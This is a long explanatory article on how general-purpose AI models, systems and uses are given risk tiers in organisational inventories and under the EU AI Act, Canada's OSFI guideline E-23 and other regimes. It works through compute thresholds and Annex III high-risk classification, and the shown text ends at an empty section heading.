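# How general-purpose AI models are given a risk tier before their uses are known

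## Is it the model, the system or the use that gets classified?

An AI inventory is an organisation's register of the AI it has. Each entry has an owner and a risk tier, such as low, medium or high, which determines how much review and control it needs. New entries go through intake, in which one person describes a proposed tool or use, another assesses it, and the organisation either admits it to the inventory or refuses it. Companies and public bodies work this way because they have more AI than they can examine closely, and they use the tiers to decide where to focus their effort.

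The arrangement assumes that whoever sets the tier knows what the tool will do. This assumption often fails for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can perform many tasks and run inside many products.

*Guideline E-23*, from Canada's bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), sets out what a model's risk rating, or tier, is used for. Under the guideline, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, a bank or insurer records a name, owner, origin and risk rating for every model it identifies. Models with more than negligible risk go into a full inventory, which also lists the version, data sources, approver, approved uses, known limitations and next review date. The rating then determines how often and how deeply reviewers examine the model, how much documentation it needs, how senior the approver must be, how closely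 staff monitor it and how soon they reconsider the rating. It can also lead to limits on use or extra safeguards. A firm may exempt the lowest-rated models from most of this if it approves and tracks the exemption. A model rated too low therefore tends to lose the scrutiny that would have exposed the error.

### Models, systems and uses

A row in the inventory can stand for a model, a system or a use. The model is the trained core of the system, which is the product that people operate. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the ChatGPT app is a system and GPT-4 was the model that powered it. A use case is narrower than either because it is a specific task with its own data, users and affected people. The US Office of Management and Budget's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) also ties the term to a specific scenario.

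The line between model and system is less settled than the ChatGPT example suggests. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that definitions were ambiguous and inconsistent about where a model ends and a system begins. They propose that a modern AI model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under that definition, a link to a customer database is part of the system. In banking, however, OSFI counts data input, processing and the presentation of results as parts of one "model", so a bank's model inventory may in practice be closer to a list of systems.

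The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, also separates providers from deployers. According to the European Commission's copy of *Article 3*, which holds the Act's definitions, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The same article defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. For a tool with one job, the deployer's actual use usually matches the provider's intended purpose. But a general-purpose AI system can by definition serve a variety of purposes, so the provider's documents may give little idea of what a particular customer will do with it.

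### A credit-scoring model and a general-purpose assistant

A credit-scoring model is easy to place in a risk tier, though the tier may be high. When the model is first assessed, the lender already knows the task (estimating whether an applicant will repay), the data, the people affected and what its staff will do with the score. These facts don't change unless someone rebuilds the model or uses it for something else. US bank examiners had a bulletin specifically on credit-scoring models as early as 1997.

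In 2026 the OCC, the federal supervisor of US national banks, withdrew that bulletin along with its other guidance on model risk. The replacement excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out actions as well as producing text, on the ground that both are novel and changing fast. By contrast, OSFI applies the same principles to every modelling technique. Singapore's central bank issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that cover all AI technologies at all financial institutions, as reported in Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026).

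A general-purpose tool is hard to place in a risk tier because its harm depends mostly on the task, the data people feed it, the people affected, the weight given to the output and the actions the system can take, rather than on the tool itself. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025), which approaches the question from the design side, similarly concludes that the use should determine which risks are relevant ("foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model). It also concludes that existing techniques do not recommend specific risks for a given use.

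Suppose a firm licenses a general-purpose assistant. Staff use it through a chat window, and the firm's engineers can also call it from their own programs. The intake form lists one use, summarising meetings, and the firm approves it. Months later, a recruiter starts pasting CVs into the chat window and asking the assistant to rank the applicants. Later still, engineers link the assistant to customer accounts, and it begins deciding applications for consumer credit.

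| | Meeting summaries | Applicant ranking | Credit decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseen at intake | Yes | No | No |
| Data | Notes and transcripts of meetings | CVs pasted in by a recruiter | Customer account records |
| People affected | Mostly the firm's own staff | Job applicants | Customers who apply for credit |
| Weight of the output | Low: people who attended can correct it | Considerable: it may settle whose CV the recruiter reads | Complete: the output is the decision |
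| Actions the system can take | None beyond producing text | None beyond producing text | Reads accounts, approves or refuses credit |

The recruiter's unforeseen use requires only a different prompt and different data, with no purchase, new code or new permission. The other unforeseen use, the credit link, requires engineering work. A firm that controls changes to its software therefore has a fair chance of noticing the credit link, but much less chance of noticing the recruiter's use.

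### One row, two rows or three

The number of rows this example fills depends on whether the firm registers models, systems or uses. A register of models has one row, because everything runs on the same model. A register of systems has two, one for the assistant as the vendor supplies it and one for the credit application that the engineers built around the model. A register of uses has three.

A model's tier can reflect what stays constant across uses, such as its capabilities and training data. But the same tier has to cover uses as different as meeting notes and lending. If a firm sets the tier by the use it foresaw, such as meeting notes, credit decisions get too little review. If it sets the tier by the worst use anyone can think of, meeting notes need the same approval as lending, and nearly every general-purpose model ends up in the top tier, so the tiers no longer distinguish between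 models. A model tier also leaves out what developers build around the model. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court attributed the fault to the system's developers rather than the underlying model, because components of the system had drawn out the behaviour.

A tier assigned to the system also covers the filters, permissions and data connections around the model. It would account for the credit link, which is a new system, but not for the recruiter, who works entirely inside the system the firm has already approved. Changing the system also doesn't always fix a fault in the model. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its model, and OpenAI got the service reinstated by adding disclosures. Sun and colleagues point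 out that the disputed data may have stayed embedded in the model.

A tier assigned to the use is closer to the harm than one assigned to the model or the system. Every row of the table above describes a use, and only a register of uses lists the recruiter's ranking separately. But a use can't be classified until somebody knows about it, and on the day of intake the firm knows of only one. Registers of uses also grow quickly. US federal agencies keep theirs by use case, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires them to count AI embedded in other software as well as standalone tools, and AI they bought as well as AI they built. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 use cases across 56 agencies, up from 1,757 the year before. Leaving out minor uses is one way to limit the number. Australia's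 federal AI policy excludes incidental and lower-risk uses that meet none of its criteria, according to *1. Basic information* from the country's Digital Transformation Agency.

Listing each use in its own row can also hide the fact that the uses share a model. If the vendor replaces that model, the summaries, the rankings and the credit decisions may all change on the same day. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) repeats a recommendation from NIST, the US standards institute, that an inventory entry for a generative AI system should record the underlying foundation model and its version. With this record, the firm can at least find every row that a change of model affects.

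Some schemes classify one object by criteria that describe another. OSFI asks for one rating per model, yet the factors it lists include the business purpose, the effect on customers and the degree of autonomy, which are largely matters of use. When OSFI consulted on its draft, financial firms asked whether using ChatGPT to summarise documents or write marketing emails could avoid the requirements for high-risk models. Munipalle, in the letter issued with *Guideline E-23*, replied that institutions can make that judgement from how they apply the model. A model used to summarise meetings can therefore have a low rating. The reply doesn't settle which rating applies if the same firm also uses that model for lending. The firm could count two models, since OSFI's definition of a model includes the input data and the presentation of results, or it could count one model with several approved uses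 and rate it by the most serious.

OSFI is clearer about externally developed models, which a firm should rate afresh because even a parent company's rating may not reflect the risk to its subsidiary. A vendor knows less than a parent company about how the firm will use the model, so a "low risk" label in the sales documents is weak evidence for an intake team.

### Legal categories and internal tiers

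Legal categories are easy to confuse with an organisation's internal tiers. A legislator or another public authority sets a legal category, which carries duties and applies to whatever meets its criteria. The organisation chooses the number of internal tiers, their criteria and their consequences. A low internal tier does not remove a legal duty, and a firm may put something in its top tier that no AI law mentions.

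Official categories also differ in what they classify. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing last updated in October 2026, summarizes the EU law as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The law's "systemic risk" category therefore applies to models. Its "high-risk" category applies to systems, though a system's purpose often determines whether it is high-risk. The US federal "high-impact" category applies to uses.

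Legal and internal risk levels may also measure different harms. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and focuses on harms to health, safety and fundamental rights. OSFI defines model risk as the risk of adverse financial impact, including legal and reputational consequences for the institution. An unfair ranking of job applicants might keep qualified people out of work but cost the firm very little, so that use could rank low on a scale of losses to the firm.

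Intake forms sometimes mix legal risk levels with business ones. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a readiness framework for organisations outside the EU, lists preliminary categories from which organisations choose one for each system. "Potentially high-risk" is a legal category, "lower-risk but contractually significant" is a business one, and "connected to a general-purpose AI model" describes what the system runs on, not its level of risk. A system that decides credit applications could fit more than one of these. Organisations are also meant to weigh actual use, affected people and modifications alongside the intended purpose. The framework has a category for uncertain cases that need a specialist, which is probably where many general-purpose tools belong at first.

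Firms have a reason to prefer whichever answer gives the lower tier. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) write that the legislator sets the Act's risk levels from the top down but leaves providers and deployers room to assess their own systems. They found no specific method for calculating risk in the EU's documents, from the 2021 impact assessment to the Commission's later guidelines. They warn that if firms choose the method themselves, some may engage in "risk hacking", adjusting what they measure until the system falls into a lighter category. Choosing whether to classify the model, the system or the use gives firms similar room. A manager who doesn't want trouble over the CV rankings can point out that the assistant already has a low tier.

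### Risk before controls and after them

Inherent risk is the risk before controls, and residual risk is the risk after them. OSFI bases the rating on inherent risk. It wants senior managers to see both, but does not expect residual risk to drive the oversight of a model. This makes sense because a safeguard that lowered the tier would also reduce the amount of checking, including checks on whether the safeguard works.

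However, two organisations can correctly report different inherent risks for identical systems. The DTA's *3. Inherent risk assessment*, guidance for Australian government bodies, defines inherent risk as the risk before any new controls are added, but with existing baseline controls in place. Suppose the firm in the example has a clerk confirm every refusal of credit. If the firm adds this check for the new system, the inherent risk is assessed without it. If clerks there have always confirmed refusals, the check counts as an existing control and the inherent risk is lower.

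Baseline controls matter a good deal for general-purpose tools because their uses drift beyond the settings where the controls apply. Munipalle warns that a model used outside a production environment (the controlled setting where a firm runs its live software) may deserve a higher risk rating than expected, since the controls built into that environment may no longer reduce the risk. The recruiter's chat window is outside that environment. The firm may test its official hiring software for bias every quarter, but those tests don't cover a ranking the recruiter gets by pasting CVs into a different program.

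## What does the EU's classification of general-purpose models tell an intake team?

The EU AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, apart from its rules for the AI systems that firms build on them. The chapter covers all such models and adds duties for a subset "with systemic risk". These duties fall on the model's provider. An employer that buys its staff licences for a model already on the EU market is not the provider and, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, doesn't have to verify that the model complies. Its intake team will still see the labels "general-purpose" and "with systemic risk" in vendors' documents, and may be tempted to turn them into a risk tier.

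### The definition and the first threshold

Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different downstream systems. The definition does not give developers a way to measure generality, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add an indicative criterion. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

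The Commission included language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions. A model trained only to transcribe speech, using 10^24 operations, meets the criterion but is not general-purpose, because it does one narrow job. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it is unusually general. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

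According to *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, the Commission first considered a threshold of 10^22. It raised the figure after deciding that several of its reference models, which universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

### Working out the compute

For large language models of the common "dense" type, the European Commission accepts a simple approximation:

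C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) and D is the number of training tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24

The model is therefore well above the general-purpose threshold but below 10^25, above which the Act presumes that a model has the capabilities associated with systemic risk. Providers' estimates may be off by up to 30%, but even the top of that range, 7.8 × 10^24, is below 10^25.

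| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Likely class if it generates text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission's "Model A" | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | Not general-purpose |
| The Commission's "Model C" | 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | General-purpose |
| The example above | 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | General-purpose |
| The same model with more data | 100 billion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10^25 | Presumed to have systemic risk |

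Models A and C are real, but the Commission doesn't name them. Model A has more than six times as many parameters as Model C but falls below the threshold because it was trained on much less text. An intake team can't infer a model's class from its size alone, and many vendors of closed models publish neither the parameter count nor the amount of training text.

The formula also leaves out some of the compute that a provider must count towards 10^25. The total includes later fine-tuning (further training on additional data) and the compute spent generating non-public synthetic training data, even samples that the provider discards. It excludes safety testing, failed experiments and the training of the larger "parent" model that a smaller model learns from in distillation. A distilled model can therefore gain much of its parent's ability while its compute count stays low.

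### Systemic risk

Article 51 classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches that threshold or the provider learns that it will. Since developers allocate compute in advance, notification may come before training ends.

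Under Article 52, a provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, for instance by using benchmark results to show that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The provider must prove its case and keep meeting its obligations while the Commission decides. Output filters and other safeguards aren't grounds for removing the classification, so it resembles an inherent risk rating, which doesn't account for new controls. The Commission also expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise over time, so a provider that can't successfully contest a classification today might succeed later.

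The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as a systemic-risk model, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, training data, inputs and outputs, and reach. The Commission adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. Under *Article 52*, a designated provider can request reassessment after six months, and the Commission must publish and update a list of systemic-risk models. That list would be a better source for an intake team than its own estimate of a model's training compute.

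Neither threshold appears to have changed in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), dated 30 July, still gives 10^23 as the indicative figure and mentions no change to either threshold in the Digital Omnibus, the law that amended the Act that year. However, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through secondary legislation and the 10^23 figure by revising its own guidelines.

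### When a customer becomes a model provider

A firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

For the 100-billion-parameter model, a third of the original compute is 2 × 10^24 operations, or training on about 3.3 trillion more tokens. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens of company documents would take about 6 × 10^19 operations, one hundred-thousandth of the original compute. Writing prompts and connecting databases involve no training, so the engineers who linked the assistant to customer accounts in the earlier example did not become model providers, although they may have taken on duties as system providers.

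If the firm neither knows nor can estimate the original compute, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other. For the example model, that lowers the threshold from 2 × 10^24 to about 3.3 × 10^22, one-sixtieth as much. A firm planning heavy retraining has good reason to get the vendor's compute figure in writing.

A firm whose modification reaches the threshold has to document only that modification and the data it used. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the firm takes on the additional duties. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

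The one-third criterion applies only to firms other than the model's original provider, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out. When that provider keeps training the model, the Commission treats every version from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if the provider sells a version under a new name. An update can change how a tool behaves without legally creating a new model, so an inventory that lists only legally distinct models would not show the change.

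*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that firms that train their own models may still be bound by the rules even if they only use the models in-house. The Commission considers the rules to apply if that internal use is essential to a service for third parties or affects people's rights in the EU.

### What documents can a firm ask for?

Article 53 requires a model's provider to supply documentation to firms that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it covers:

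- the model's intended tasks and acceptable use policies
- its architecture, parameters, and the types and formats of its inputs and outputs
- instructions, infrastructure and tools for integrating it
- the type and origin of its training, testing and validation data, and how the provider curated them

The provider must also publish a summary of its training content and have a copyright policy. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) note in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* that the EU's AI Office, which enforces the model rules, can request details of design, training and energy consumption that downstream firms have no right to see.

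The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter includes a standard documentation form that separates what downstream firms receive from what only authorities receive. For systemic-risk models, the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* direct providers to send the Code's safety framework and model report to the AI Office. Only harmonised standards, not the Code, can create a legal presumption of compliance. The European Parliament reports that the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

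A firm whose staff only use a vendor's chat window can't demand the downstream documentation under Article 53, because it isn't integrating the model into a system. It probably can once its engineers start building the credit application. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to supply the documentation unless the model has systemic risk. Models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A release that looks new in 2026 may still fall within that transition period, because later versions can count as the same model.

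### Using the label at intake

An intake team can infer from the general-purpose label that the tool can probably do far more than the use listed on the form. If the model also has the systemic-risk label, its provider must test it adversarially, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The team can ask the vendor about this work, most of which the team could never do itself. But the provider may not have met these duties, since the label shows only that they apply.

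An intake team can't tell from the label how a model will be used. If the assistant in the earlier example runs on a model with systemic risk, the model has the same label whether the assistant summarises meetings, ranks applicants or decides credit applications. Meeting summaries would probably be a minimal-risk use, and the European Commission notes that the Act prescribes no obligations for such uses. Credit decisions can make a system high-risk. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that a system can cross the Act's risk tiers when a firm repurposes it. A small model trained only on loan records isn't general-purpose, yet it could make the same credit decisions.

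The label is also a poor way to choose between vendors. Smith and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 already exceeded the training-compute threshold of 10^25 operations, so most leading assistants probably do now. If a firm took a missing label to mean low risk, the small credit model could get through with little review.

### The case of ESM3

A missing label can also be misleading about the model itself. ESM3 is a family of models that design proteins. Given part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, they predict the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) divides a biological attack into seven steps and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. These ratings are subjective, based on ESM3's documentation and not tested by experiment, and other researchers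 doubt that such tools add much real-world risk.

Even if the ratings are right, the Act's systemic-risk rules may not cover ESM3, because they apply only to general-purpose models. ESM3 does not generate human language, and it resembles a model the Commission gives as an example of one out of scope, trained only to simulate physical systems. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, which suggests that legislators had biological models in mind. But the Commission would still have to accept that many tasks within one science amount to "significant generality".

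Qureshi and colleagues write that even the smallest version of ESM3, which is free to download for research, took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, above the 10^23 threshold. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens they report for this version, which give about 6.5 × 10^21 operations under the Commission's formula. The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the version that is easiest to misuse meets neither the compute criterion nor the language criterion, and the gap in the classification is wider than they describe.

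They recommend that the Commission designate ESM3 under a broader reading of "generality" and revise its guidelines to match. A slower option would be to amend the Act so that the Commission could designate dangerous models that aren't general-purpose.

The European Commission has practical reasons for keeping a simple threshold. Many developers have to check whether the rules apply to them, and no list of tasks could cover everything these models do. Compute reflects both model size and training data, and developers can estimate it before training begins, whereas capability tests need a trained model. Compute is therefore a sensible first filter, though ESM3 is a good reason to designate exceptions. Until the Commission does so, an intake team at a biotechnology firm should have a biologist assess a protein-design model, whatever its EU label.

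## When does EU law treat a general-purpose system as high-risk?

The EU classifies AI models without regard to how people use them, but whether an AI system counts as "high-risk" depends heavily on its use. Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a system is high-risk if it plays a certain role in a regulated product, or if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III. Firms may sell and use high-risk systems, but providers must meet requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight, among other things, and deployers have duties too. The vendor of a general-purpose assistant may struggle to tell whether its product is high-risk, because it may never have decided what the assistant is for.

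The most detailed official reading of Article 6 is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026 in three parts covering general principles, regulated products and Annex III. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, but in *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says it expects national authorities to follow them. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, says in its guide *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* that a provider that departs from them will need a file setting out its reasons.

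The May draft still seems to be the current text. The consultation on it closed on 23 July 2026, and Secure Privacy reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, covers that month's meetings of the Act's AI Board and Advisory Forum and doesn't mention an adoption. So the wording could still change, including the paragraph that matters most for general-purpose systems.

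### The regulated-product route

Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. To be high-risk under this article, a system must be such a product, or its provider must intend it as a safety component of one. The law on that product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, an outside check that the product meets the rules. Some product laws let manufacturers rely on harmonised standards instead of an outside body. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus that amended the Act, confirms that manufacturers keep this option.

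The Omnibus also redefined a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. According to the recitals, a system meant solely for user assistance, convenience, automation or better performance has no safety function, even if it is part of a regulated product.

A general-purpose assistant that explains the menus of a hospital device would normally count as user assistance, but it could still meet the second part of the definition if a wrong answer might lead a nurse to set a dangerous dose. Most office assistants would not become high-risk by this route. Industrial machinery is now largely outside it too, because the European Union moved machinery to a part of Annex I where few of the Act's provisions apply directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery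 law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### The Annex III route

Article 6(2) is the route that matters for most general-purpose tools. Annex III covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Annex III names particular uses within each of these areas, so being used in one of them isn't enough to make a system high-risk. The European Commission treats the list of uses as exhaustive, although it can amend the list through secondary legislation.

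Of the three uses in the earlier example of the firm with one assistant, two are on the list. Ranking job applicants falls under point 4(a), which covers recruitment and selection, and deciding applications for consumer credit falls under point 5(b), which covers creditworthiness. Summarising meetings is not listed. Point 5(b) concerns natural persons, so it would not cover a system that assessed only companies, from their balance sheets. The Commission would also exclude a check on an owner who personally backs a company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary.

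The European Commission reads the recruitment entry broadly. It covers systems that appreciably influence a hiring decision, even if they don't make it, for instance by drawing up a shortlist or putting some applicants ahead of others. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even though recruiters can overrule it, because the ranking is a main input to their decision.

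Human review therefore can't take a system out of Annex III. The Commission reasons that a reviewer doesn't change what the system is for, and that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The clerk who confirms credit refusals may affect the firm's inherent risk rating, but doesn't change the credit system's legal category in the EU.

Whether a system is high-risk depends partly on who it is for. A job seeker might give an assistant a CV and a job advert and ask how to improve the CV. The European Commission places a system designed for this outside the recruitment entry, because the candidate controls it and the employer never sees the result. A system that compares the same two documents for the employer and scores the fit is high-risk. A general-purpose assistant can do both, and the two prompts may differ by only a few words.

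### Four exceptions, and the profiling rule

A system intended for an Annex III use can be exempt from the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if its provider shows that it meets at least one of four conditions and does no profiling. The exemption exists because some systems are used in sensitive areas without materially influencing anyone's decision. The European Commission wants authorities to interpret the conditions narrowly and treats them as exhaustive, so a provider can't obtain an exemption by arguing more generally that its system poses little risk.

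| Condition | A task the Commission would exempt | A task it would not |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Checking an applicant's bar membership against the official register | Marking documents in a case file as "useful" or "less useful" |
| (b) Improving finished human work | Flagging errors and contradictions in a completed assessment | Checking a person's decision and producing a substantially different one |
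| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Auditing past hiring decisions using anonymised data | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| (d) Preparing for an assessment | Giving a benefits officer references to the relevant law | Recommending an outcome in a particular case |

A single prompt can move a general-purpose assistant from an exempt use to a high-risk one. The European Commission would exempt a system that only writes job descriptions from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has already chosen, because the recruiter has made the decisions that affect applicants. If the system works out the qualifications itself from a rough description of the job, the Commission considers it high-risk. A recruiter could make both requests in the same conversation.

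Summarizing meetings can also come close to being a high-risk use. A summary of a budget meeting falls outside Annex III, but a summary of a job interview is used directly to assess one person. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems*, a law firm's commentary, describes the exempt tasks as ones that involve no assessment of the specific case. A summary that only shortens the interviewer's notes might meet that description, but one that brings out the candidate's "strengths and weaknesses" probably wouldn't.

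A system that profiles people can't qualify for any of the four exceptions. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as work performance, economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, since it may involve no judgement or prediction about them. The European Commission gives the example of a system that looks for inconsistencies in hiring decisions, which could meet condition (c). If the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it loses the exception, even though it isn't profiling the applicants.

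Ranking applicants fails both tests because it evaluates them and predicts how well they will do the job. The firm's credit application also fails because it evaluates each customer's economic situation and then makes the decision itself.

The exceptions suit systems that do one narrow task. The vendor of a general-purpose assistant would have to explain in writing why the assistant doesn't profile people, which is hard because it will profile almost anyone if a user asks. A firm that uses the same model to build a tool that only schedules interviews could explain this much more easily.

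The provider assesses whether its own system is high-risk. It must document the assessment before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. The EU kept the registration duty in the Omnibus but cut some of the information providers must enter. The Commission encourages buyers to look up these entries, and an intake team could easily add this check. Authorities can overrule the assessment and fine the provider if they find that it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

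### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Annex III applies to systems "intended to be used" for the listed purposes, though a couple of entries are worded differently. The European Commission equates this phrase with "intended purpose" in Article 3(12), which depends on how the provider describes the system. The provider has to classify the system before placing it on the market or putting it into service, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. If the intended purpose includes none of the listed uses, the system can't be high-risk under Annex III.

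Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers uses outside the intended purpose that a provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour. For example, a vendor that sells a transcription tool only for meeting notes can guess that some managers will ask the tool which member of staff contributed least. That would be foreseeable misuse, but it wouldn't make the tool high-risk.

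A system's intended purpose determines whether the high-risk requirements apply. It also affects how the provider meets them, since nobody can test whether a system is accurate enough without knowing what it is meant to do. Foreseeable misuse becomes relevant once a system is high-risk, because the provider must then consider it when managing risks.

The two concepts are easy to distinguish when a product has a narrow purpose. The European Commission gives the example of software for evaluating tenders. Some bids may come from self-employed people, and selecting self-employed people for work is an Annex III use. The software isn't high-risk merely because it could in theory evaluate such a bid, as long as in practice it selects or excludes the proposal rather than the person.

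### Paragraph 12

In paragraphs 10 to 13 of the draft, the European Commission applies the concept of intended purpose to systems with many purposes. It first asks providers to describe the intended use unambiguously, including each context if there are several. Paragraph 12 then explicitly addresses general-purpose systems with a three-part test.

The Commission first considers whether the provider's written materials, from advertisements to contracts and usage policies, taken together, present the system as broadly applicable across contexts and functions.

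The second is whether those materials consistently limit the system's application or exclude high-risk uses. If they don't, the Commission will treat the intended purpose as including high-risk uses, which makes the system high-risk. The Commission considers this especially likely where such uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do.

A provider can't avoid the high-risk category merely by excluding high-risk uses, for example in its terms of service, if its examples or its positioning of the product effectively promote those uses. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

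Under paragraph 12, a provider that markets a system for every purpose is in effect presumed to intend the uses in Annex III, unless it consistently excludes them. Under paragraph 13, the provider still assesses whether the system is high-risk, under the authorities' supervision.

Paragraph 12 also blurs the line between intended purpose and misuse. Whether a use is foreseeable was previously relevant to misuse, which by definition falls outside the intended purpose, but here it helps establish the intended purpose itself. The tender example shows that a system isn't high-risk just because it is capable of a high-risk use. But a broadly marketed system apparently is high-risk if it is capable of such a use and its provider says nothing about that use.

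The European Commission doesn't explain whether a provider could satisfy the test with a general exclusion of "all uses listed in Annex III" or would have to name the uses in terms that a recruiter would recognise. It also doesn't mention technical measures, such as training an assistant to refuse requests to rank applicants. A refusal would probably support a written exclusion but might not replace one, since Article 3(12) refers to the information that the provider supplies.

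### Two ways to sell the same assistant

The vendor of the firm's assistant could describe the same product in two ways.

| | Broad version | Limited version |
|---|---|---|
| Slogan | One assistant for every team and every task | Drafts, summarises and searches company documents |
| Examples on the website | Meeting notes, sales emails, shortlisting applicants | Meeting notes, sales emails, finding a clause in a contract |
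| Instructions for use | No limits on tasks | Users must not assess job applicants, staff or borrowers |
| Terms of service | One clause excluding "high-risk uses" | The same exclusions as in the instructions |
| Likely category under the draft | High-risk | Not high-risk |

The broad version is an easy case because the website advertises an Annex III use, and the clause in the terms can't override that. It is harder if the vendor removes the shortlisting example and keeps the rest. The slogan still covers recruitment, but the vendor no longer promotes that use, and the terms exclude it. Authorities could treat the clause as a "consistent" limit or as a bare assertion, depending on how strictly they read paragraph 12. Many real assistants are probably in this position.

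If the vendor's wording makes the assistant high-risk as sold, a firm whose staff only use it to summarise meetings is still deploying a high-risk system. A literal reading would give the firm a deployer's duties for a use that nobody considers dangerous. The general-principles part of the draft doesn't address this. A firm that copied the legal category into its own inventory would put meeting notes in the same tier as lending.

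With the limited version, the assistant isn't high-risk and the recruiter's ranking is outside its intended purpose. The ranking is still an Annex III use, and Article 25 determines who takes on the provider's duties for it.

The credit application is classified the same way in both versions. The firm's engineers designed it to decide who gets credit, so the firm has set its intended purpose, and the vendor's slogan doesn't change that.

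An intake team that wants to predict the legal category therefore needs the vendor's sales pages and instructions as well as the contract. It should also keep dated copies, since a vendor can add a recruitment example to its website after the firm has approved the tool.

### The dispute over paragraph 12

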